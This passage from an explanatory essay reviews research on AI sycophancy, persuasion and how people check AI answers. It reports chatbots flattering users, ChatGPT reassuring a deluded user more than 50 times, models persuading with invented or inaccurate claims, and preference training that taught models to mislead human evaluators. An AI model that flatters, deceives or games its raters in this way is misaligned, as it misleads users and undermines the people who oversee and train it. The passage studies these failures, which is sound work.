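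Employers who discounted the proposals also had no other way to find good freelancers. Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Visible characteristics, such as a freelancer's reputation on the site, were a poor substitute for proposals because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers lost almost nothing overall, because competition on price reduced wages by 5%.

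Those hiring figures come from a simulated market in which employers don't adapt, for example by setting a trial task. The comparison over time is also not an experiment, so other things may have changed, including the kind of coding people outsource. A signal that took 90 seconds to produce was probably unusually easy to destroy, so a long report or a book might keep more of its value as a signal.

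### Complex papers with little behind them

In science, readers have often taken difficult language as a sign that the writer knows the subject. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, so a higher score means text that is harder to read. Complexity in this sense is almost the opposite of fluency, but it worked as a cue for the same reason, because precise, complex prose about a technical subject used to be hard to write without knowing the subject.

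The researchers collected 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They identified probable AI assistance by comparing the words in each abstract with those in older abstracts written by humans and in versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. For papers posted from 2023 onwards, they treated publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough sign of quality.

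More complex papers were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with its help. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. One would expect this if authors with weaker papers left more of the writing to the model, as in the example where a polished proposal counts against its author.

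Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI language often disguises weak research. But they measure quality by reviewers' verdicts, so the language can't have misled the reviewers very much. It would be more likely to mislead someone who only skims the abstract. Reviewers may also have recognised AI-sounding prose and marked it down, in which case the research may have been no weaker. The detection method misses authors who edit the model's text heavily, so the AI-assisted group probably overrepresents those who edited it little, which could exaggerate the reversal.

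Losing the old cue has some benefits, because that cue also misled readers about good scientists who wrote poor English. After adopting language models, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% more for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. These are only associations, since productive authors may have been more likely to adopt the tools. But they suggest that difficulty writing in English had limited how much some researchers could report. The extra papers also gave reviewers more to read.

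### Longer explanations and surer readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied readers who, unlike employers and reviewers, mostly didn't know the subject. They showed 301 people in the United States answers that GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o had given to exam and trivia questions. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 40 answers was right.

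The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50% and perfect judgement 100%. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities, which the participants couldn't see, scored 75% to 78%. The probabilities therefore contained usable information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

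In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how long the explanation was and how sure it sounded. The longest explanations were typically 64 to 115 words long, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

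Readers gave lower estimates when the reply began with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A confident tone can therefore be a useful cue if it tracks accuracy.

This improvement came from selecting ratings afterwards, and it did not make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate. The researchers had also chosen questions that the models answered correctly only about 50% to 63% of the time. Today's models would make fewer mistakes on such questions, so people who trusted them as much would be misled less often. That would not make people better at spotting the remaining errors.

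### More facts, whether or not they are true

Average persuasion reveals little about discernment. What matters is whether true arguments move people more than false ones.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured both persuasion and accuracy in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Of eight strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals, supplying facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

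An AI system fact-checked 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
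| Choosing the reply that a second model predicted would persuade most | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | no significant change | +4.9 points |
| Instruction to use made-up information | no significant change | −2.5 points |

The number of claims seems to explain the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. Under the most persuasive combinations of settings, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16.0% inaccurate. Someone who talked to the most persuasive AI therefore heard about three times as many accurate claims (15.5 instead of 4.7) and seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 instead of 0.9).

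After allowing for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate ones added persuasive force. This offers reassurance that lies aren't unusually powerful, but it doesn't show that inaccurate claims persuaded people less than accurate ones. The made-up information condition can't settle that question, because the instruction barely changed how accurate the claims were.

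In the group's next study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models competed with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations. The people they were trying to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

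Debaters didn't do significantly better with coaching from a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The researchers closed the gap only by slowing the AI down and shortening its messages to about the length of a debater's. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

The amount of information may be another signal that used to take effort to produce. A person who could produce 37 relevant facts in 15 minutes had usually studied the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, but their data can't separate this from other explanations. For instance, each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing.

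Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

These are correlations, since nobody assigned the false claims at random. Mistakes by the automated fact-checker would also make people look worse at spotting falsehoods than they were, but the fact-checker would have to make many mistakes to hide a strong ability.

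In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity. This shows that AI can also persuade people when real money is at stake, but not whether people can tell true claims from false ones, because every persuader argued for the same cause.

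Among people who replied when the researchers contacted them again, usually about ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single misleading conversation may therefore do limited lasting harm, though people talk to assistants many times.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

A cleaner test has the same AI argue for a true conclusion with some people and a false one with others. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran this test in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated how likely it was to be true, and then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. A fact-check of the theories in the first three experiments classed 91% as false, so arguing against them nearly always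 meant arguing for the truth.

The table shows how many points people's beliefs moved on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column measures discernment, and is positive when people moved further towards the truth than towards the falsehood.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Advantage for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | −1.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | +1.0 |
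| GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 | +6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | +9.2 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | −2.4 |

When the chatbot was free to invent evidence, truth had no consistent advantage. In the first two experiments the difference was close to zero, and the upper ends of the confidence intervals put truth's advantage at about one point in the first and four points in the second.

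The participants' ratings gave little sign that they had noticed the false claims. In the first experiment, 26.5% of the claims made in favour of a theory were false, compared with 11.8% of those made against one. Participants nevertheless rated the arguments in favour as somewhat stronger, and rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased. Ratings in the second experiment were similar. However, a combined analysis of all four experiments reports better ratings for the chatbot that argued against the theories. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, so the ratings are less certain than the changes in belief.

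Some people were harder to persuade than others, but they were not more discerning. Those who trusted AI more changed their views more in both directions, while frequent AI users changed theirs less overall.

### Whether people respond to good evidence

Mercier and others who think people are hard to fool can answer much of this well by pointing out that facts moved people more than stories did, and that a short conversation made many people doubt a false theory. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to theories about events that are still developing. On this view, people follow good evidence, and AI can give them more of it.

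The third row of the table supports this view. When GPT-4o had to use accurate information, it remained about as good at arguing against the theories but became roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting them. Part of the drop occurred because, in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. But even among conversations in which it followed instructions, arguments against the theories moved people about three points further than arguments for them (p = .045). The false side had a weaker case when it could use only accurate information, and people responded to that.

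Costello and colleagues found two other signs of an advantage for truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. Some of this gap may come from the scale. Belief started at about 55, so a 40-point rise meant reaching near-certainty at 95, while a 40-point fall meant dropping only to 15.

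The other sign came from the fourth experiment, in which 1,272 people wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced the share willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by about 9 points at most, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. They may also have been wary of looking foolish by posting about conspiracies, which would discourage posts about true ones too.

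People respond to evidence, but in these conversations they couldn't tell real evidence from invented evidence. Their beliefs became more accurate when the chatbot was truthful and less accurate when it wasn't. The clearest example is GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Its users ended up closer to the truth because of how OpenAI had built the model, not because they were better at judging arguments.

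A later correction also helped. After the first experiment, a second chatbot told people that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. People could still change their minds, but the correction depended on knowing in advance which claims were false.

The participants were discussing subjects they were unsure about, and the main measurements came right after the conversation, before they had time to check the claims. People who know a subject, or who stop to look things up, should do better. But looking up each claim would not always be enough. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. The chatbot had mostly picked true facts and left out the context that would have explained them.

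## Checking habits and which checks work

People who can't tell whether an answer is true by reading it can still check it. A habit of checking can protect even those who never notice that an assistant agrees too easily, but only if the checks could reveal a mistake.

### What people say about their own checking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with AI and said they had thought critically about 59% of them.

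For each task, they also rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do it and in their own, from 1 to 5. Each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halved the odds that someone reported thinking critically about the task, while each extra point of confidence in themselves raised those odds by about 30%.

Checking less is sensible when a tool is good at the task. It becomes a problem when people's confidence doesn't match the tool's accuracy, and the survey didn't measure whether it did. Low confidence could also result from checking, since people who find mistakes in an AI's work will lose confidence in it.

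In this study, "critical thinking" was a broad category that included rewording a prompt and fixing the tone of an email. Of the 319 participants, 114 mentioned comparing the output with an outside source when they explained what they had done. One of them, a nurse, checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 participants mentioned looking at the sources the AI had cited. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to look for relevant laws found that it often invented material to support whatever he was arguing, and checking it by hand took up valuable time.

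Self-reports like these probably make people look more careful than they are. People can't report mistakes they didn't notice, and Lee and colleagues showed participants examples of critical thinking before asking about it, which may have encouraged some to say they did it. Some participants also confused doing less work with thinking less critically, often when they were happy with the output.

### What conversations and forum posts add

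Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) uses chat records rather than users' memories. The company used an AI model to search 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude, all from one week in January 2026, for 11 behaviours such as checking a fact. About 12% of the conversations produced a finished item, such as a document or a working program. Users in these conversations gave more direction at the start; for example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to make their goal clear. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning.

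People may stop looking for problems when something looks finished. Anthropic also suggests that they may check the work outside the conversation, by running the program or showing the document to a colleague, and that some finished items, such as a page design, contain few facts to check. The differences are small, and these records can't show what caused them.

Users who kept refining Claude's output were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who didn't. This may be partly because longer conversations give people more chances to do so. Questioning Claude's reasoning may also be a weak check, because it relies on Claude's own answer.

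People who have already noticed sycophancy sometimes invent their own tests for it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and it supported every one. Another noticed that it replied "You're correct" whenever they pushed back, even when they were wrong. A third had learned to skip the compliments and go straight to the content.

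The researchers found these posts by searching for 73 terms related to sycophancy, so the posts can't show how many users run such tests. They also can't show how well the tests work, because nobody checked the results independently.

### Wrong answers that people could have checked in their heads

Experiments can show what people do when they are given a wrong answer and are free to reject it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. They could check this in a few seconds by adding the two prices. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the right answer is 5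 cents.

Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, and they did so on about half of the puzzles. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, each with a short explanation. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot followed it. The last column, discernment, is the difference between the other two.

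| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, no time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

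People in the first experiment followed the chatbot's wrong answer four times out of five, even though they could have checked it in their heads. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway. People with no chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. When the chatbot was set to give the wrong answer, people who had access to it got 69% wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Its errors therefore added about 14 percentage points to the error rate. People consulted it on only about half of these puzzles, so the effect when they did was probably about twice that.

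The chatbot's mistakes resembled sycophancy in that they matched what many people were already inclined to think. Access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Payment and feedback helped a good deal. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more distrustful of the chatbot.

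Everyone in that group received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered. If it was mainly the feedback, the lesson for everyday use is limited. A programmer soon finds out that code doesn't run, but someone who takes bad advice about a friendship may never learn it was bad. Even this group solved only 46% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64% when they had no chatbot.

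People who reject a wrong answer don't always find the right one. Across all the experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73% of the time. They rejected its answer and found the right one in 20% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in the other 7%.

### Lessons in using AI

Schools that can't give feedback after every answer could instead explain in advance how chatbots go wrong, but a short text may not be enough. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru gave high-school students maths puzzles along with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well. Students adopted the wrong suggestions about half of the time, and the text did not significantly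 reduce this. Those who read it also ignored more of the right suggestions, so it seems to have made them trust ChatGPT less without helping them tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

One short text is a weak way to teach, and other lessons may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson on AI improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task.

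Lessons can also change what people type, and therefore how the assistant responds. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied people who worked on a ranking task with an AI over several turns. Users' mistakes carried over into the AI's advice, and both the advice and the users' final results got worse. A lesson on AI and prompting made the AI less likely to repeat a user's wrong ranking outright, but it did not stop the errors from spreading in other ways.

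This makes it risky to check an answer in the conversation that produced it. The user's mistake is already there, and the assistant may treat it as settled.

### A man who asked more than 50 times

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, had an extreme example of such a conversation. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported his story in the *New York Times* in August 2025, after reading his entire exchange with ChatGPT. Brooks was 47 and had no history of mental illness. In May 2025, shortly after OpenAI had withdrawn its most flattering version of GPT-4o, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. He then offered some ideas of his own about mathematics, and ChatGPT told him they were insightful.

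Over 21 days and about 300 hours, Brooks came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He thought it could break the encryption that protects the internet and make a force-field vest possible. He wrote about 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

Brooks noticed that something might be wrong and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, at one point asking whether he sounded delusional. It reassured him each time. Asking ChatGPT could not have shown him that his doubts were right.

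He also looked for outside opinions, writing to security experts and government agencies to warn them about the discovery. Hardly anyone replied, and he could learn very little from their silence, because experts ignore most unexpected messages from strangers, right or wrong.

Describing the discovery to Google's Gemini, which Brooks used for work, finally helped him. Gemini replied that the chance of it being real was close to zero. When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it admitted that the discovery was not real.

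Brooks might not have fared better if he had used Gemini from the start. Hill and Freedman gave parts of the original conversation to Gemini and to Anthropic's Claude and let them continue it, and both responded much as ChatGPT had. Gemini may have helped Brooks mainly because he described his story to it in a new conversation, without hundreds of pages of earlier agreement.

This is only one case, and an extreme one. Almost any outsider would have doubted a recruiter's claim to have broken the internet's encryption after three weeks of work. A plausible but wrong idea is much harder for a second chatbot to catch.

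### Six checks on one claim

Brooks's 50 reality checks failed because ChatGPT would have given the same reply whether or not the discovery was real. People can judge any check the same way, by asking beforehand how its result would differ if the answer were wrong. Statisticians would express this as a likelihood ratio, but a rough guess is often enough.

Suppose a woman sells candles online and redesigns her home page at the end of October. In October, 40 of her 1,000 visitors bought something, and in November 52 of 1,000 did. She tells an AI assistant that the redesign raised her sales and that she plans to pay $3,000 to have the rest of the site redone. The assistant congratulates her and helps her write instructions for the designer. In fact, the redesign made no difference, and sales rose because people were buying Christmas presents.

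The table ranks six ways she could check, from least to most informative.

| Check | Would the result differ if the redesign hadn't worked? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "are you sure?" | Hardly | Seconds |
| Ask a neutral question in a new conversation | A little, and it may bring up Christmas | A minute |
| Present the opposite view as her own | A little more, and it exposes empty agreement | A few minutes |
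| Ask another model | Somewhat, unless it makes the same mistake | A few minutes |
| Look at last year's sales | Usually | Ten minutes |
| Show the old and new pages to visitors at random | Yes, with enough visitors | Nine or ten months |

When the candle seller asks whether the assistant is sure, it may reassure her, as ChatGPT reassured Brooks, or it may treat the question as disagreement, apologise and change its answer. Either way, it is responding to her rather than to her sales figures. Sticking to its answer doesn't prove much either. One programmer in Lee and colleagues' survey kept asking an AI tool for a different way to fix an error, and it kept recommending the same wrong fix. Asking again can expose a real mistake, such as an arithmetic error, but she would need to check the new reasoning herself to know that it had.

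Asking a neutral question at least avoids telling the assistant what to say. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested this in *Ask don't tell*. They wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, social relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into ten versions that stated a view instead. They sent them all to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy.

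Questions produced almost no sycophancy. AISI's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of the study, reports that sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher when the user stated a view. Scores rose further as the user sounded more certain, from a plain statement to "I believe" to "I am convinced". Views in the first person also drew more sycophancy than the same views attributed to "the user". Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

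These results support asking "Is this true?" instead of stating that it is. They don't show that the answers to questions were more accurate, because the researchers chose topics with no clear correct answer. Neutral questions also score low partly because they give the model no opinion to agree with. The size of the gap depends on the graders too, since the choice of grader affected the scores more than the topic did. All of the prompts were artificial and led to a single reply, so the study doesn't cover long conversations like Brooks's.

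The candle seller could open a new conversation, give both months' figures and the date of the redesign, and ask what might explain the rise, leaving out her opinion but keeping the facts. A Reddit user who recommended neutral questions suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of saying that they had felt unwell after eating one and asking about allergies. That wording is more neutral, but it leaves out an important fact, the symptom that prompted the question.

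A good reply would mention Christmas, and might add that a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five. But the assistant can't know which explanation is right, because it has only the figures she gave it. This check is most useful for giving her another explanation to look into.

Plutarch's test goes further. In another new conversation, the candle seller could pretend to think that the redesign did nothing and the rise is a coincidence. If the assistant agrees, its earlier congratulations were very weak evidence that the redesign worked. If it disagrees, she has learned more, because it is defending the redesign without her encouragement. But an assistant that agrees too easily will seldom object, so she may not get this evidence even if the redesign worked.

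Models can run a version of this test on themselves. *SWAY* (2026) reports that telling models not to be sycophantic had mixed results and sometimes made them more sycophantic. Asking them to consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in most models. It made Claude Haiku, which already tended to resist users' views, resist them even more. The prompts included worked examples, so users who only add a sentence to their question may see less benefit.

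Asking another model helps only if the second model doesn't make the same mistake. Some Reddit users said Claude or Gemini had criticised work that ChatGPT praised. But every model Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's side, so switching models may not remove the slant. Models also learn from much of the same text, so two models may repeat the same popular error.

As an invented example, suppose the second model is the discriminating assistant from the earlier table. It endorses 90% of right ideas, and its yes would normally raise someone's belief from 50% to 82%. If it endorses 60% of the wrong ideas that the first model also endorsed, its yes raises the belief only from 50% to 60%. The candle seller should therefore describe the situation to the second model from scratch, in neutral terms. If she pastes in the first assistant's reply and asks whether it's right, the second model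 may just agree with it.

Her sales records from last year are a better check because they contain information that no chatbot has. If sales rose just as much last November, when there was no redesign, Christmas probably explains the rise. If they stayed flat, the redesign looks more likely to have worked, although more advertising this year could also explain the rise. A web search would usually be less useful, and searching for "website redesigns increase sales" would mostly find people who say they do.

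The most reliable check is an experiment in which she shows each visitor either the old page or the new one at random and compares how many people buy. Christmas would then affect both groups equally. But so few visitors buy anything that she would need about 4,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 4% to 5.2% of visitors buying. At 1,000 visitors a month, that would take nearly ten months.

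### What checking costs

The candle seller should start with last year's records, even though she would learn more from the experiment. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the redesign did nothing, and that if it did nothing, she could see this in the records 80% of the time. Ten minutes of looking would then save her $1,200 on average (0.5 × 0.8 × $3,000), apart from the occasional false alarm. That is worth ten minutes to most people, but many checks take much longer or protect much less.

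In Lee and colleagues' survey, 44 of the 319 participants gave lack of time as a reason for not thinking critically. One sales representative said she used AI to save time because she had to meet a daily quota or risk losing her job. Checking every message carefully would use up much of the time the AI saved her.

Fifty-eight participants also said they had trouble inspecting AI answers, for instance because they didn't know the subject well enough. Expertise helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When a bare AI suggestion was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the public 76%. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, but people who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

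Too much caution can also lead to mistakes. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a study of students using ChatGPT for quizzes, students answered wrongly after ignoring correct advice in 14.6% of cases and after following incorrect advice in 4.1%. This doesn't prove that they were too suspicious, since ChatGPT may have given far more correct than incorrect advice. But if an assistant is usually right, students may gain more marks by using its correct answers than by catching its wrong ones.

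Leaving the checking to an AI is easier, but people may get worse at checking for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who discussed possible misinformation with a chatbot. They judged it more accurately while the chatbot was helping, but their accuracy without help fell over the four weeks of the study. The researchers think dependence on the chatbot or tiredness within each session caused at least part of the decline.

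Nobody can check everything, so people need some way to decide when to check. Waiting until an answer seems suspicious works badly with sycophancy, because agreement rarely seems suspicious. Deciding by how serious a mistake would be works better, because it doesn't depend on noticing anything odd. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 116 participants said that possible bad consequences had made them think critically. One used ChatGPT to help write professional development records that pharmacists must submit for review, and she double-checked them because a mistake could have led to a suspension.

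This works well for decisions like hers and the candle seller's, which can be checked against records or rules. It is harder with a quarrel, where there is nothing to look up or test. For someone who has fallen out with their sister, the best outside source is usually the sister, and the next best is probably a friend who knows them both.

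## Human ratings and reviews as oversight of AI output

People who judge an assistant's answers often affect more than their own decisions. AI companies train models on people's ratings and track users' votes after release, and employers ask staff to approve what the models produce. If these raters and reviewers mistake agreement for accuracy, their errors can affect even users who are careful themselves.

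### How a rating becomes a habit

In preference training, raters usually pick the better of two answers to the same request, and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes mathematically when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training, makes a model more sycophantic. Roughly, this happens if, among the answers the model would already give, those that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than the rest.

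Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time and corrects them the other half. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a standard form of training multiplies the odds of agreement by 55/45 raised to a power. The power is larger when developers let training move the model further from where it started. The table shows how often the model agrees after training.

| Power | Raters prefer agreement 55% of the time | Raters prefer correction 55% of the time |
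|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% |

Training can therefore turn raters' slight preference into a nearly fixed habit in the model, good or bad. Raters don't need to be very discerning for training to instill a good habit, but they do need to favor the better response on average.

Hiring more raters helps only if they make different mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias. Companies often check quality by seeing whether raters agree, but raters who all make the same mistake will pass that check.

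### Which answers raters prefer

The best-known evidence that raters reward sycophancy comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic had collected for training to find which features predicted raters' choices. Matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed the chance of a rater choosing an answer by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

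Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair of answers, one that convincingly agreed with the user and one that explained why the user was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The agreeing answers weren't addressed to the crowdworkers, so most of these mistakes probably happened because they couldn't tell which answer was right, not because they wanted their own views confirmed.

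The preference model used to train Claude 2 also made mistakes, choosing the agreeing answer over a correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the agreeing answers, because the corrections gave no reasons and the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score on a similar preference model. When the corrections included explanations, the model usually chose them, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time.

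Later work suggests that raters are more discerning than these results imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied three sets of human ratings, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

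| Ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers acting as the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: votes from real users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three sets. The preference for agreement was also often strongest where the user deserved it, as it would be for a discerning rater. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose users strongly preferred agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. This may be because they were the only group judging answers to their own requests, but the three sets also differ in many other ways.

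These results weaken the common view that sycophancy comes from raters who like being agreed with. They don't rule out preference training as a cause, because it can amplify even a slight bias toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that if most claims in a set are valid, raters can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model that agreeing is rewarded.

### Evaluators who accept more wrong answers

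Even raters who want the truth can reward the wrong answer if they don't have time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes mistakes harder to catch. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

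| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | All judgements wrong before training | All judgements wrong after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators accepted many more of their mistakes. In the first row, evaluators were right less than half the time. They used the full three minutes on questions and slightly more time than before on programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

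Evaluators had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. They therefore had to rely partly on the model's own argument.

A later review of the code, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), found serious problems with the training. The model giving out rewards was never given the passages. The model answering the questions was given only a short opening excerpt, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to sound convincing instead. When the reviewers supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

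They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests with people, so the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these particular models still stands. But the experiment no longer shows that ordinary preference training produces such models. It is better evidence of what can happen when the source of the reward can't check the answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

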